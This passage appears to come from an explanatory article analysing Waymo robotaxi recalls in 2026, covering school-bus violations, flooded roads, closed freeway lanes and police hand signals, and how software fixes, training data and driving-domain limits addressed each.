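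Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and released a fix between November 5 and 17. The new software no longer prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. Engineers could have made this change by rewriting a rule, as the description suggests, or by retraining a planner on examples of cars waiting. The filing lists the type of remedy as "Software", which covers both. It gives no details of the data, if any, used to train the new prediction method, or of how Waymo tested the fix beyond "successful validation".

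The violations continued. CBT News reported that the Austin school district recorded five in November and another on December 1. Some of the November violations may have involved cars still waiting for the fix, but the December one could not have. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the remedy was adequate. According to Claims Journal, most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished the update. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no citation involving a school bus since March 2026. These accounts could both be true if a later change worked, but the lack of citations could also mean that nobody recorded the violations or issued tickets.

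At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on January 12, 2026, and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Human drivers in five other vehicles also passed the bus. Changing the software's priorities could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped correctly and was acting on wrong information from a person. Koopman calls remote assistance "the unlikely hero" of rare cases and wants companies to take its effectiveness more seriously. It can get a car through a situation that its network can't handle, but only if the car requests help and the person answers correctly.

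A simpler way to reduce the risk was to keep Waymo's cars off the roads while children were being picked up and dropped off, as the Austin school district had requested in a letter. This would have limited the operational design domain by time of day. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo about the letter, but the remedy in the recall filing consists only of software changes.

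### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Unlike the system in Koopman's flooded-road example, this car detected the danger but responded wrongly, so more pictures of floods might not have helped.

The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 cars, describes this as an interim remedy that used weather controls and map changes. Waymo was still developing the final remedy. The report does not explain why the software slowed the car but did not stop it. A car that stopped for every sheet of water would block traffic after ordinary rain, so a lasting fix may depend on judging depth better, which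 data could help with.

### Closed freeway lanes

The clearest case of a failure that came back involves freeway construction. The first two rows of the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The other two come from *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Rivers and Wilkins, 2026), which draws on a later filing.

| Dates in 2026 | Failure | Waymo's response |
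|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramp | Restricted freeway driving until it had operational measures in place |
| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software from June 16 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Updated the software on November 6 |
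| November 9 | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | Stopped using freeways nationwide after California banned its cars from them |

Waymo said the spring incidents happened because some cars failed to recognise the construction zone and some gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A shortage of training examples could explain the first problem, while the second concerns how the software ranks dangers. The June remedy addressed both and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved how it identified planned construction in advance and expanded what remote assistants could do. It is not clear from the filing whether Waymo improved recognition by retraining the network, though that is the usual way to do it.

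Waymo's cars returned to freeways on June 25, and by October they were entering closed lanes again. The raw numbers hardly improved. The July filing lists 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and the later one lists 11 incidents in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. But neither count comes with the number of freeway miles driven. If the cars drove three times as far on freeways in the autumn as in the spring, the June update may have worked fairly well and still left enough failures to worry a regulator.

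The 13 entries also show how the Good–Turing estimate can mislead. If an engineer sorts them by whether the car passed a closed ramp or drove between cones, each kind occurs more than once, so the estimated chance of something new is zero. But the estimate assumes that cases are independent. Twelve of the 13 occurred on two days, and cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, so the entries amount to far fewer than 13 independent cases.

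A less familiar failure followed when a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing all the lanes of a California freeway with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that he had never heard of this manoeuvre when he first met it as a driver, but that he slowed down and stayed behind the police. He had no examples to learn from, but he knew what police with flashing lights usually want drivers to do. Construction zones, by contrast, are common on American freeways, and any operator could collect thousands of examples.

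California's motor vehicle department called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", although Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. The November recall covers all 4,488 cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy. Until one is ready, the fix is to narrow the cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they are allowed to drive.

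### An officer's hand signals

On the same day in November, Waymo filed a second recall, for intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. The recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had already completed the software update on November 6, so there has been little time to see whether the failure will recur.

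More photographs of police officers would probably not have prevented this failure. Once the officer is hidden, the camera shows an ordinary intersection, and the right action depends on a signal the officer gave a moment earlier. The software has to remember that signal and follow it until the officer gives a new one. Engineers could write that as a rule, or train a network on recordings in which officers disappear behind trucks and come back. Either way, someone first has to decide how long the car should wait for an officer who has left.
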